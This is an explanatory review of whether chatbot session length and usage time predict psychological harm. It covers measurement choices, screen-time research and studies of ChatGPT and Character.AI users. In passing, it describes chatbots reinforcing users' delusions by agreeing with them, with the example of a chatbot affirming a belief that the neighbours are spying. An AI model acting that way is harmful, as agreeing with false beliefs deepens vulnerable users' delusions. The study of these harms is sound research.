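# Session Length as a Warning Sign of Psychological Harm from Chatbots

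## What do session length, turn counts and usage frequency measure?

Session length is the time a person spends in one continuous stretch of using a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Character.AI. Most people use chatbots for tasks and questions, but some use them for company or comfort, and some users have suffered serious psychological harm. Companies and legislators want to catch such cases early, and many have chosen time as the warning sign because they reason that longer use means greater risk. Some laws already require a reminder at three hours.

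A company that runs a chatbot has the text and time of each message, but it does not know whether the user slept last night, has friends, or believes what the chatbot said. It can search the text for signs of trouble, but this is laborious. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab, reports about 36 million automated classifications of 3 million conversations and warns that some of them are wrong. Subtracting one timestamp from another takes almost no effort, so time serves as a proxy for things that are harder to measure. How good a proxy it is depends partly on which measure of time is used.

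### The units

A turn is one message from the user or the chatbot. A conversation is one chat thread, which a person may leave and resume days later. A session is a stretch of continuous use that ends after a chosen period of inactivity, often 30 minutes, and it may span several conversations. Daily duration is the number of minutes per day a person spends with a chatbot, measured from logs or estimated by the person. Frequency is how often the person uses the chatbot, and tenure is how long ago they started, in months or years.

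Not all researchers use the words this way. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform where each user has one permanent thread, and a new session starts after 30 idle minutes. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records from American households, and its sessions never span two conversations. Anyone comparing "average session length" across papers should first check how each one defines a session.

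These measures can also change by different amounts in the same people. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore chatbot platform, to a warm or a businesslike persona, both running on the same underlying model. Over 18 days, the warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1%, total time by 10.6%, and chat rounds (a user message plus the reply) by 24.2%. Similar increases in chat rounds can also accompany different behaviour. In first sessions, users who opened socially and users who opened with a request for knowledge both had about 16% more rounds with the warm persona. The knowledge-seekers also got 18.7% more files, such as images and reports, while the social users showed no significant increase in files.

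### Three users, one day

Three hypothetical people use chatbots in different ways. The chatter starts a new chat every 90 minutes from eight in the morning, ten in all, and sends 20 messages in each, 30 seconds apart, for a total of 200 messages. The office worker keeps one chat open in a browser tab all day and types a question every 50 minutes, twelve in total. The programmer spends six hours supervising a coding agent, a chatbot that writes and runs code on its own, and types an instruction every 20 minutes from start to finish, 19 in total.

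The chatter sends far more messages, while the office worker has the window open for more hours, though an open window is weak evidence of anything. *Activity Frames* (2026), which describes a system for logging screen activity, acknowledges that its time measure cannot distinguish attention from presence, so a person who walks away with the display on still accumulates minutes.

The programmer's turns are the hardest to count. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers and found that an agent makes an average of 8.8 calls to the language model to carry out one request. The programmer's 19 instructions would then count as 19 turns, 38 with the agent's final replies, or about 170 if every model call counts. Messages logged under "user" may also come from software, such as system reminders and scheduled check-ins. In the records behind *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote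 74.8% of these messages in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 30.8% in another agent, OpenClaw. OpenAI's Codex instead undercounts turns. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that it logged exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it did.

Session time is not a much better measure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) calls it an imperfect proxy because the longest single turns in its coding sessions last almost an hour, during which the person may be reading along or away from the computer.

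### From timestamps to minutes

The duration of a voice chat can be measured by adding up the length of its audio clips, but text chats record only when each message was sent. Phang and colleagues needed one measure for both, so they estimated duration from the gaps between messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the whole gap. If it took longer, they counted 15 seconds for the message.

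If we count only the user's own messages, each of the chatter's chats lasts 9.75 minutes (19 gaps of 30 seconds, plus 15 seconds for the last message), and all ten total 97.5 minutes. The office worker's total for the day is twelve times 15 seconds, or three minutes. The programmer's total falls from six hours to under five minutes.

The rule counts pauses of up to a minute in full and longer ones as 15 seconds. That seems fair for an idle browser tab, but it undercounts the time of slow writers. Someone who spends two minutes on each message about a failing marriage has only an eighth of that time counted. When Phang and colleagues checked the rule against real audio lengths, its estimates roughly tracked them but tended to be low. They expected it to miss time spent composing text. They still preferred it to counting messages, because people often put several questions into one typed message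 but ask them one at a time aloud.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, which reflects that minimum, and individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes and users of an emotionally expressive voice 6.16, though the minimum may account for some of that difference. Because nobody averaged half an hour a day, "heavy use" in this trial is very different from three hours at a stretch. The trial also measured only part of some people's chatbot use, since about a third of participants reported using other assistants more than a few times a week.

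### Where a session ends

The usual 30-minute cut-off has a weak basis. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 study of web browsing. The researchers in that study took the average gap between actions, 9.3 minutes, and added one and a half standard deviations (a measure of spread) to get 25.5 minutes, which later researchers rounded up to 30.

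Halfaker and colleagues thought the cut-off could be derived from the data. They plotted the gaps between a person's actions on a logarithmic scale and usually found two peaks, one around a minute (pauses within a sitting) and one around a day (pauses between sittings). They set the cut-off at the gap equally likely to belong to either group. Across a dozen datasets it ranged from 14 minutes, between video games, to 335 minutes, between questions on a programming forum, and they recommended an hour as a general rule. Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2010), in *What's in a Session*, had studied the browsing of about a thousand students and found no dip between short and long gaps. The number and length of sessions changed smoothly as they varied the cut-off, so they called the choice "purely arbitrary".

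Neither team studied chatbots, where pauses also make it hard to tell when a session has ended. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that most pauses within a conversation are short but that some last several days. Still, the cut-off seems to matter only moderately for averages over many users. In the household data from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, a 15-minute cut-off gives 449,391 ChatGPT sessions and a two-hour cut-off gives 391,282, about 13% fewer. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes, and their main results held.

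An alarm goes off for one person, however, and there the cut-off can decide the matter. Here are the three invented users again:

| | Chatter | Office worker | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 200 | 12 | 19 |
| Conversations | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions at a 30-minute cut-off | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Longest session, 30-minute cut-off | about 10 min | a single message | 6 h |
| Longest session, 60-minute cut-off | about 10 min | 9 h 10 min | 6 h |
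| Longest session, 90-minute cut-off | 13 h 40 min | 9 h 10 min | 6 h |
| Duration by the OpenAI–MIT rule | 97.5 min | 3 min | 4 min 45 s |

Each of them has the longest session under one of the cut-offs. Depending on the cut-off, a three-hour alarm would go off for the programmer alone, for the programmer and the office worker, or for everybody, even though their behaviour is the same in each case. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) applied three published methods of separating brief from sustained use to the same phone-app logs and got three different thresholds. Published studies often don't report such choices, so a reader comparing two of them cannot tell whether their results differ because people behaved differently or because the studies measured use differently.

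### The harms

The harms at issue are loneliness, emotional dependence, problematic use, delusions and self-harm. In their trial, Fang and colleagues measured the first three by questionnaire but did not measure delusions or self-harm. Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, however much company a person has. They scored actual company separately, as "socialization". Emotional dependence is feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use is use that is hard to control and continues despite harm to sleep, work or relationships. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and a chatbot can reinforce one by agreeing with it. Self-harm here includes suicide.

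There is no reason to expect one number to track all five harms. The questionnaire for problematic use covers preoccupation and loss of control, so its scores are likely to rise somewhat with hours of use. Loneliness has no such built-in link, since a lonely person may talk to a chatbot all evening or hardly use it. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely casual ones, and they conclude that high usage alone cannot explain how people fare. Dependence might show up as frequent use, such as twenty short visits a day, without any long sessions. A delusion probably needs many exchanges to grow, so total turns or weeks of contact would be more informative than the length of any one session. A person in crisis may send a single message in a very short session. These are expectations, and evidence could overturn any of them.

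### Correlation, cause and change

Researchers usually report the link between time and harm as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at either extreme one quantity can be calculated exactly from the other. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. In the trial, Phang and colleagues found r = −0.217 between total time and change in socialization, meaning that people who spent longer with ChatGPT tended to end up seeing others less. The square of that is 0.047, so just under 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed goes along with time spent. The rest goes along with other factors, including chance and measurement error.

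The p-value for that result, below 0.001, means that a correlation this large would rarely occur by chance if there were no real relation. It does not mean that the correlation is large. But r measures how closely all users fit a single straight line, so if harm falls mainly on the heaviest users, r can be small even when a few of them are seriously harmed.

We also can't infer causes from r. A divorce or job loss could leave someone with both more free evenings and more distress. That event would then be a confounder, and the chatbot might not have contributed to the distress. Distress could also come first and lead to more use, which is reverse causation. The trial offers slight evidence of this: participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more (r = −0.09, less than 1% of shared variation), and their later use can't have caused that initial difference. Extreme scores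 also tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement, even when nothing has caused a change. This is called regression to the mean, and Phang and colleagues suspect it explains their odd finding that the least sociable participants tended to become more sociable during the trial.

A difference between heavy and ordinary users does not imply that a given user gets worse as they use a chatbot more. Phang and colleagues compared users of ChatGPT's voice mode with each other and also followed individuals over time. "Power users", who on some day had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages, had conversations with more emotional cues, such as pet names, than a random sample of users did. But among power users who had been active on at least 14 days, the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell over time for most and rose for a minority. Some of the falls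 could be regression to the mean, since people entered the group on an unusually heavy day.

A fixed limit in hours compares people with each other, but not with their own past use. A three-hour daily limit would flag someone every day if they had contentedly spent three hours a day with a chatbot for a year, but it would miss someone whose daily use rose from twenty minutes to two hours in a fortnight. The provider already has the timestamps that show this increase.

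## What has screen-time research found about hours and well-being?

Researchers have run thousands of studies on how many hours of television, video games or social media are too many, mostly in children and teenagers and mostly about depression, anxiety and behaviour. No body of research that large exists for chatbots yet, so a time limit for them seems plausible largely because of this older work.

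### The averages

In *An umbrella review of the benefits and risks associated with youths’ interactions*, Sanders, Noetel and colleagues (2024) put 102 meta-analyses on a common scale. Each meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, and together they covered 2,451 studies and 1.9 million participants. Only 43 results met the review's standard of statistical certainty, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.33. The correlation between social media and depression was r = 0.12, which means the two share about 1.4% of their variation.

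Such averages mix very different situations. More screen use was associated with poorer literacy (r = −0.14, or 2% of the variation), but with better literacy when parents watched with their children (r = 0.15). In 20 of the 21 health results, real differences between studies accounted for more than half of the spread in their findings. Sanders and colleagues also rated 95 of the 102 meta-analyses at medium to high risk of bias.

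Reverse causation is possible here too. *Electronic screen use and children's socioemotional problems* (2025) pooled 117 studies that followed 292,739 children over time. Screen use predicted later emotional and behavioural problems, and problems predicted later screen use, both with a coefficient of b = 0.06. Squaring that coefficient gives a shared variance of less than half a percent, though this is only a rough guide because the coefficient comes from a regression. The coefficients were larger for video games, at 0.32 for gaming predicting later problems and 0.44 for problems predicting later gaming.

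Long hours can still serve as a warning sign even though the link between hours and unhappiness runs both ways. If unhappiness leads children to play more games, long hours are a clue to that unhappiness even if the games do nothing to them. The direction matters when deciding how to respond, because taking a game away from a child who plays to escape bullying does not stop the bullying.

Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, pooled up to 153 longitudinal studies and kept the different media apart. They left out studies that measured only addictive or problematic use, so their figures concern how often and how long children used something. Social media use predicted a range of later problems, none of them strongly:

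| Social media use and… | r | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| depression (Sanders and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| later depression (Teague and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| later self-injurious thoughts and behaviour (same) | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| later aggression, rule-breaking and similar behaviour (same) | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| later substance use (same) | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| later problematic internet use (same) | 0.21 | 4.4% |

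The last row fits the expectation that problematic use would correlate more strongly with hours than other harms do, though it is based on only four studies. For anxiety, Teague and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05, which they could not clearly distinguish from zero.

*There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated* (Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues, 2024) pooled 46 studies of young people and concluded that the research cannot support claims of harm. The average correlation was 0.061, according to a summary in Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems*. Ferguson's team treated anything below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice, a test that Teague and colleagues' 0.09 for depression would also fail. The two estimates are close, at 0.4% and 0.8% of shared variance, and the teams disagree mainly about whether a number that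 small deserves attention.

Ferguson also criticized the Teague paper. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on associations between digital media*, he put the predictive value of screen time for mental health at "barely 1% or less" and suspected that even this was too high. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, welcomed the paper but warned that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. Both have a point, since only about a fifth of the effect sizes accounted for how the children were doing at the start. Ferguson's complaint about publication bias (the tendency of positive results to get published more easily) is weaker, because the tests showed it for only two associations, neither involving depression or anxiety.

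In *New Study Demonstrates Weak Correlations Between Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, Ferguson describes a separate analysis of thousands of young people in the UK and attributes the weak correlations to other stresses in their lives. One way to test that explanation is to change how much people use social media and measure the effect. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them a week with less social media. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia fell during that week, but loneliness did not change significantly. Because the participants chose whether to cut back, their hopes for the week may explain part of the improvement.

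### Small averages in large groups

A correlation of 0.12 can be nearly useless for judging one person and still matter for a country. Suppose we split ten million teenagers in half by how much they use social media, and separately in half by how depressed they are. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of the heavier users fall in the more depressed half, compared with 46% of the lighter users, a gap of roughly 380,000 teenagers. If social media caused even part of that gap, a health ministry would have reason to care. But someone who guessed that a particular heavy user was in the more depressed half would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

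Teague and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time and across many people. But a warning sign has to work for individual users, so this is only weak support for using session length as one.

Averages can also hide larger effects in some people, and adolescents who already have a mental illness are an obvious group to check. National Elf Service's *Critical lack of evidence about social media use and youth mental health* describes a meta-analysis of seven studies, covering 2,893 adolescents from clinical samples, that found r = 0.08 between time on social media and symptoms such as anxiety and low mood. That corresponds to 0.6% of the variation in symptoms, no more than in the general surveys. This doesn't rule out a stronger link, because symptoms vary less in a sample where everyone is fairly unwell, and that alone can shrink r.

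Age looks like a more promising guide to risk, and a fixed limit for all ages would ignore it. Teague and colleagues found a stronger link between social media and depression at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11. A Melbourne study of nearly 1,200 young people, reported in Neuroscience News' *Two Hours of Daily Social Media Linked to Teen Depression*, found that girls aged 12 and 13 were the most vulnerable.

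### Is there a threshold near two and a half hours?

A recent study of adults appears to offer a threshold for break reminders. Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Cincinnati analysed 183,300 surveys of people aged 18 to 70, collected over eleven years. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Heavy social media use linked to depression* (2026), a link with self-reported depression appeared at 150 minutes of social media a day in every year of the data. Hans Breiter, one of the authors, called the result "a damning picture" and said that social media harms people across the lifespan. But the surveys covered different people each year, so they can't show that social media causes harm.

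HealthDay's *150 minutes of social media daily tied to depression in adults* (2026) explains where the 150-minute figure came from. The researchers trained a model to predict who had reported depression from their survey answers. They then used Shapley values, which split each prediction into the contributions of the separate answers. At 150 minutes a day, the contribution of social media use went from neutral to positive, meaning that it raised the predicted likelihood of depression.

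A crossing point like this can appear without any threshold in the world. Shapley contributions count up or down from the model's average guess. Take a simple model in which every extra minute raises the estimated risk by the same amount. The contribution of social media is then

contribution = slope × (the person's minutes − the average minutes).

With a slope of 0.02 percentage points per minute and an average of 150 minutes, the contribution is −0.2 points for someone at 140 minutes and +0.2 for someone at 160. The sign changes at 150 minutes because the contribution is calculated relative to the average, so the change doesn't mean that people are affected differently past that point.

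The researchers' model was more flexible than this, and two details favour a real bend. HealthDay describes a shift from neutral, which suggests a flat stretch before the rise, and the figure stayed the same for eleven years, although average use probably changed. Even so, the model was not good at picking out individuals. Given one person who reported depression and one who did not, the full model, which used more than social media minutes, ranked the person who reported depression higher between 65% and 73% of the time, depending on the year.

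A much smaller study, *What Explains the Association between Usage of Social Networking Sites*, arrived at almost the same number. About 230 participants reported their daily hours and filled in a depression questionnaire. The researchers used a regression equation to find the hours at which the predicted score reached the questionnaire's cut-off for risk of mild depression. They got 2.54 hours, close to the participants' average of 2.59. An ordinary regression line always passes through the point where average hours meet the average score, so the result mostly shows that the average participant scored close to the cut-off. A group with slightly lower depression scores would have produced a higher threshold.

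Other studies report different thresholds. The Melbourne researchers found more depressive symptoms a year later among adolescents who used social media for two hours a day or more. Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports a threshold of three hours a day for London children aged 11 and 12, and its researchers believe lost sleep is largely responsible. The University of Cincinnati's *UC study* (2025), which covered nearly 65,000 American students, gives a threshold for loneliness of 16 hours a week, or about two hours and twenty minutes a day. A comparison of people above and below two hours can only produce a finding about two hours, so these similar figures don't show that the studies agree on a threshold of two to three hours.

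*Associations Between Social Media Use and Anxiety and Depression Among Older Adults* divides 15,986 people into four bands of use, which makes it possible to look for a point where anxiety starts to rise faster. The share with anxiety was 18.2% among those who used social media for up to an hour a day, 19.5% at two to three hours, 20.6% at four to five hours and 27.6% at six hours or more. The share seems to rise more steeply only at around six hours, and anxious people with little else to do may make up much of the top band.

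An alarm at 150 minutes would also pose a practical problem because it would go off every day for the typical teenager. The average American teenager now spends nearly five hours a day on social media, including YouTube, according to the World Happiness Report (2026).

### Guesses and logs

Nearly all of these hours are guesses. People have to add up dozens of short visits, many made while doing something else, and they are bad at it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) gathered 106 comparisons of self-reported media use with use logged by devices or accounts. Self-reported and logged use correlated at r = 0.38, so the two share about 14% of their variation. The participants' average guess came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

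This could mean that the true link between hours and depression is a good deal stronger than the surveys show. If people's errors are random, they blur the link, and we can estimate by how much. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the correlation between guesses and real use. Taking the logs as the truth, an observed 0.12 would imply

0.12 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.32,

or about 10% of shared variance where the raw figure gives 1.4%. That would still be a weak guide to any one person, but nobody would call it noise.

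However, the errors may well not be random. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy depended on their well-being. If depressed people overestimate their screen time, surveys will show a link between hours and depression even where none exists. Teague and colleagues' results hint at both problems. Links between social media and positive development, such as self-esteem and resilience, were stronger when devices recorded the use. Links with depression were weaker when clinicians or research staff assessed the symptoms than when children reported their own.

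Parry and colleagues' review also compared logged use with questionnaires on problematic use. This may be its most useful result for a provider that keeps its own logs and doesn't need users to guess their hours. Across 40 comparisons the correlation was 0.25, so logged use and problematic use share only about 6% of their variation. This result was fairly stable from study to study, whereas the one for guessed hours varied a lot. Logged hours, even when accurate, are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they can stop.

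### Addictive use and total time

The best-known study of whether difficulty stopping predicts harm better than hours of use is *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025). It used data on 4,285 American children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which enrolled them at about age ten. In the second, third and fourth years of follow-up, the children answered questions about compulsive use, difficulty stopping, and distress when they could not use social media, phones or video games. They rated statements about, for example, playing games to forget their problems or feeling the need to use social media more and more, according to Columbia University's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*.

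The researchers then grouped children whose answers had followed similar patterns over time. Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025) reports that for social media, 10% had high scores, another 31% had rising scores, and the rest stayed low. For mobile phones, nearly half of the children scored high throughout and a quarter had rising scores. For video games, the children fell into only two groups, one with consistently high scores and one with consistently low scores.

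In the fourth year, children and parents answered questions about the children's suicidal thoughts and behaviour. About 5% of the children had shown suicidal behaviour, ranging from preparations to attempts. Compared with children whose addictive use of social media stayed low, those with rising scores had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85) and those with high scores had 2.39 times the risk (1.66 to 3.43). Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes.

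Xiao concluded from this that governments should move away from generic limits on screen time and look for addictive patterns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Ferguson took the study to show that time spent on screens does not predict mental health.

The study doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the comparison was uneven. The researchers measured screen time once, at about age ten, four years before the outcome. They measured addictive use three times, the last in the same year as the outcome. Older measurements tend to predict less. In Teague and colleagues' data, the coefficient linking social media to depression was 0.12 over follow-ups of up to a year and 0.03 over more than three years. Some of the statements about addictive use also come close to measuring distress directly, such as the one about playing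 games to forget problems.

Other researchers studied the same group of children and did find links between hours and symptoms. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* measured time on social media in four yearly waves, and more time appeared to come before worse symptoms, according to AJMC (2025). *Screen time and mental health* found that screen time predicted later symptoms of depression and conduct problems. In *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use*, social media time was associated with depression, especially among heavier users, but not with anxiety. The measure that failed to predict anything in Xiao and colleagues' study was a single early total for all screens, which is very different from a year of daily logs.

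The finding about addictive use is still valid, but it has limits. Orben suggested that poor self-control might explain both the addictive use and the mental health problems. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at York, noted that the study did not test whether troubled children turn to screens. Addictive use could still serve as a warning sign in either case.

It would be a blunt one, though. If we apply the two risk ratios to the shares of children in each group, and assume 5% overall, then suicidal behaviour occurred in about 3% of the low group, 7% of the rising group and 8% of the high group. An alarm for high or rising scores would flag 41% of the children and catch about 60% of those with suicidal behaviour. More than nine in ten of the flagged children would not have shown any. (These are rough figures, because the published ratios are adjusted for other differences between the children.)

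The survey of older adults allows a more even match, because the same people answered questions about hours and about social media addiction at the same time. After adjustment for other characteristics, those who used social media for six hours or more a day had 1.44 times the odds of anxiety of those who used it for an hour or less. People with social media addiction had 2.81 times the odds of people without it. Odds ratios for groups of such different sizes are hard to compare, so here are the raw counts, treated as if each measure were an alarm for anxiety:

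| Who gets flagged | People flagged | Of these, anxious | Share anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours a day or more | 1,028 | 284 | 27.6% |
| Four hours a day or more | 5,162 | 1,136 | 22.0% |
| Social media addiction | 3,253 | 1,140 | 35.0% |
| Everybody | 15,986 | 3,218 | 20.1% |

The four-hour alarm and the addiction questions identify almost the same number of anxious people, but the alarm flags about 1,900 more people overall. Of the people it flags, 22% are anxious, compared with 20% if people were picked at random. A larger share of the people flagged by the six-hour alarm are anxious, but it misses more than 90% of anxious people. The addiction questions may do better partly because anxious people describe all their habits more negatively, and a single survey can't show how much of the difference this explains.

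The wider literature has similar findings. *Social media use and adolescent mental health* (2026), a review of 72 earlier reviews, found weak and inconsistent links for general use but consistent links with ill-being for problematic use. The reviewers suspect that many studies of general use were too small to detect an effect reliably. They are probably right, but smaller effects take more participants to detect, so any effects these studies missed aren't necessarily large.

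### From feeds to chatbots

The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommended time limits in 2016, but its 2026 policy sets none, according to EdSurge's *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (2026). In the policy statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich (2026) argue that screen limits alone are too narrow a way of looking at children's media use. The Academy describes the links between media use and well-being in adolescents as small and variable, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *AAP calls for system-level changes to improve children’s digital media environments* (2026).

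In *A Child-Friendly Digital World* (2026), the American Academy of Pediatrics doesn't give parents a time limit, but tells them to consider the particular child, the content, how the child calms down, what the media use crowds out, and how the family talks about it. The Academy also asks manufacturers for designs that nudge children to stop, but doesn't specify after how many minutes.

Much of this should carry over to chatbots. There is no obvious reason why hours with a chatbot would be a better indicator of a person's state of mind than hours on Instagram, and a three-hour limit is no better justified than a 150-minute one as the point where risk really changes. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, urge researchers to correct the persistent weaknesses of earlier work on digital harms before large numbers of studies on AI and young people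 appear.

However, the content of an hour varies even more with chatbots than with video feeds. In a pilot study of 60 young adults, described in epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), those with more depressive symptoms saw fewer positive and more negative videos about relationships, even after the researchers accounted for total screen time. A feed selects from videos that other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes each reply in response to one user and can adapt to that user as the conversation goes on. Two people may each spend two hours with the same chatbot, one working on a tax return and the other discussing a theory that the neighbours are spying, with the chatbot agreeing at every step. The screen-time syntheses did not measure delusions, so they offer no estimate of the second conversation's effect.

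It is also unclear which older medium chatbots most resemble. If games showed larger effects than other screens because games respond to the player, then the figures for games may be a better guide to chatbots than the average for all screens, but this is a guess. Teague and colleagues found too few studies of chatbots to pool their effects across outcomes.

Chatbot providers are better placed than screen-time researchers were to notice when someone is finding it harder to stop. Xiao and colleagues had to wait a year between questionnaires to see this in a child, but a provider might learn it the next morning from a message such as "I was up until four talking to you again".

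## Do people who use chatbots more feel worse?

On average they do, but only slightly, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the time they spend with chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier and from a roughly year-long study that followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

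Fang and colleagues randomly assigned their 981 participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice, or talked to an engaging voice that expressed more emotion. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as what they felt grateful for) or non-personal (such as history).

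The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialization with real people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, and they reported more problematic use.

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so if the people who spoke had ended up less lonely than the people who typed, voice would have been the likely reason. But participants decided for themselves how long to continue beyond the daily minimum, so the result about time is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

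In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, each coefficient for time gives the difference in score associated with one standard deviation more daily use. A reader could easily mistake this for the difference per minute, which would exaggerate the link fourfold if, for example, the standard deviation were four minutes.

The same table probably makes the results look more certain than they are. It lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the error. Five questionnaires from each of 981 people make 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives exactly 4,896. The analysis seems to have treated five answers from one person as answers from five people. If people's answers hardly changed from week to week, the true margins of error would be about √5, or 2.2, times as wide as the published ones.

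The link with socialization probably holds despite this problem. Phang and colleagues analysed the same trial using each person's change in socialization and found a correlation of −0.217 among 981 people, which is about seven standard errors from zero.

### Two versions of the result

The paper's conclusions about voice and topic changed between versions. According to the first abstract, voice seemed to protect people against loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics slightly raised loneliness, and non-personal topics were associated with more dependence among heavy users. The latest abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It emphasizes instead that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whatever their condition.

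The latest version is more convincing. Even in the first version, a mixed model (a regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person) showed no effects of the conditions. The more striking findings came from comparing conditions at different levels of use. This loses some of the benefit of randomization, because the condition may itself affect how much people use the chatbot. Users of the engaging voice tended to spend longer with ChatGPT than text users, so someone who types for ten minutes a day is further from their group's norm than someone who talks to the engaging voice for ten minutes, and the two may differ in other ways too.

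The researchers decided which voice each participant got, but a participant's personality and circumstances could influence how long they used the chatbot. Those differences could produce the same pattern by themselves, so it doesn't follow that time matters rather than the chatbot's design.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that ChatGPT use was associated with lower loneliness overall across both studies. This is consistent with the finding about heavy users, because if most people became a little less lonely and heavy users improved less, more time would still be associated with more loneliness at the end. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or taking part in a study could also explain the overall improvement.

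The narrow range of use is a bigger limitation. Over the four weeks, the average participant spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT in total, and the heaviest user spent about 13 hours. Some participants may have had an occasional long session that their averages don't show, but the trial provides no direct evidence about people who regularly chat for three hours at a time.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

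Phang and colleagues could study much heavier use because they had access to OpenAI's records. They compared power users of voice mode with a random sample of users and surveyed more than 4,000 people on their views of ChatGPT. In both the platform data and the trial, people with very high use reported more dependence.

Emotional conversations were rare, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of them, even among the power users. The few people who had emotional content in a large part of their conversations were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. Most of the heaviest users turned to ChatGPT mainly for other things, such as looking up facts or learning a language.

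Using these results to justify a time limit has two problems. The survey included only people who chose to answer it, and people who feel attached to ChatGPT may be more willing to answer questions about it. Power users were also identified by how many messages they sent, not how long they spent chatting.

Still, the concentration matters for how we read every average in this field. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 99 users in 100 but raises the loneliness of the heaviest 1% by two standard deviations, a large effect. If time spent follows a bell curve, the correlation between time and loneliness across all users is only about 0.05, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in loneliness. The correlation would be somewhat higher with a longer tail of very heavy users. A researcher with a thousand participants would have about ten of these heaviest users and could easily report no link.

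A survey that finds a correlation of r = 0.05 is as compatible with a tiny effect on everybody as with a large effect on a few heavy users. Distinguishing them requires separate results for the heaviest users, which most studies don't report.

### Surveys of people who use chatbots for company

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed more about themselves, or lacked support from other people.

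The last finding suggests that heavy use is more informative when we also know its purpose. The survey gives more reason to worry about an hour spent on companionship than an hour spent on a fantasy adventure, even though the sessions are the same length.

Stanford (2026) announced the study by claiming that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. Diyi Yang, who led the work, said more carefully that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The finding about small social networks suggests the opposite order, in which people lack company first and then turn to a chatbot.

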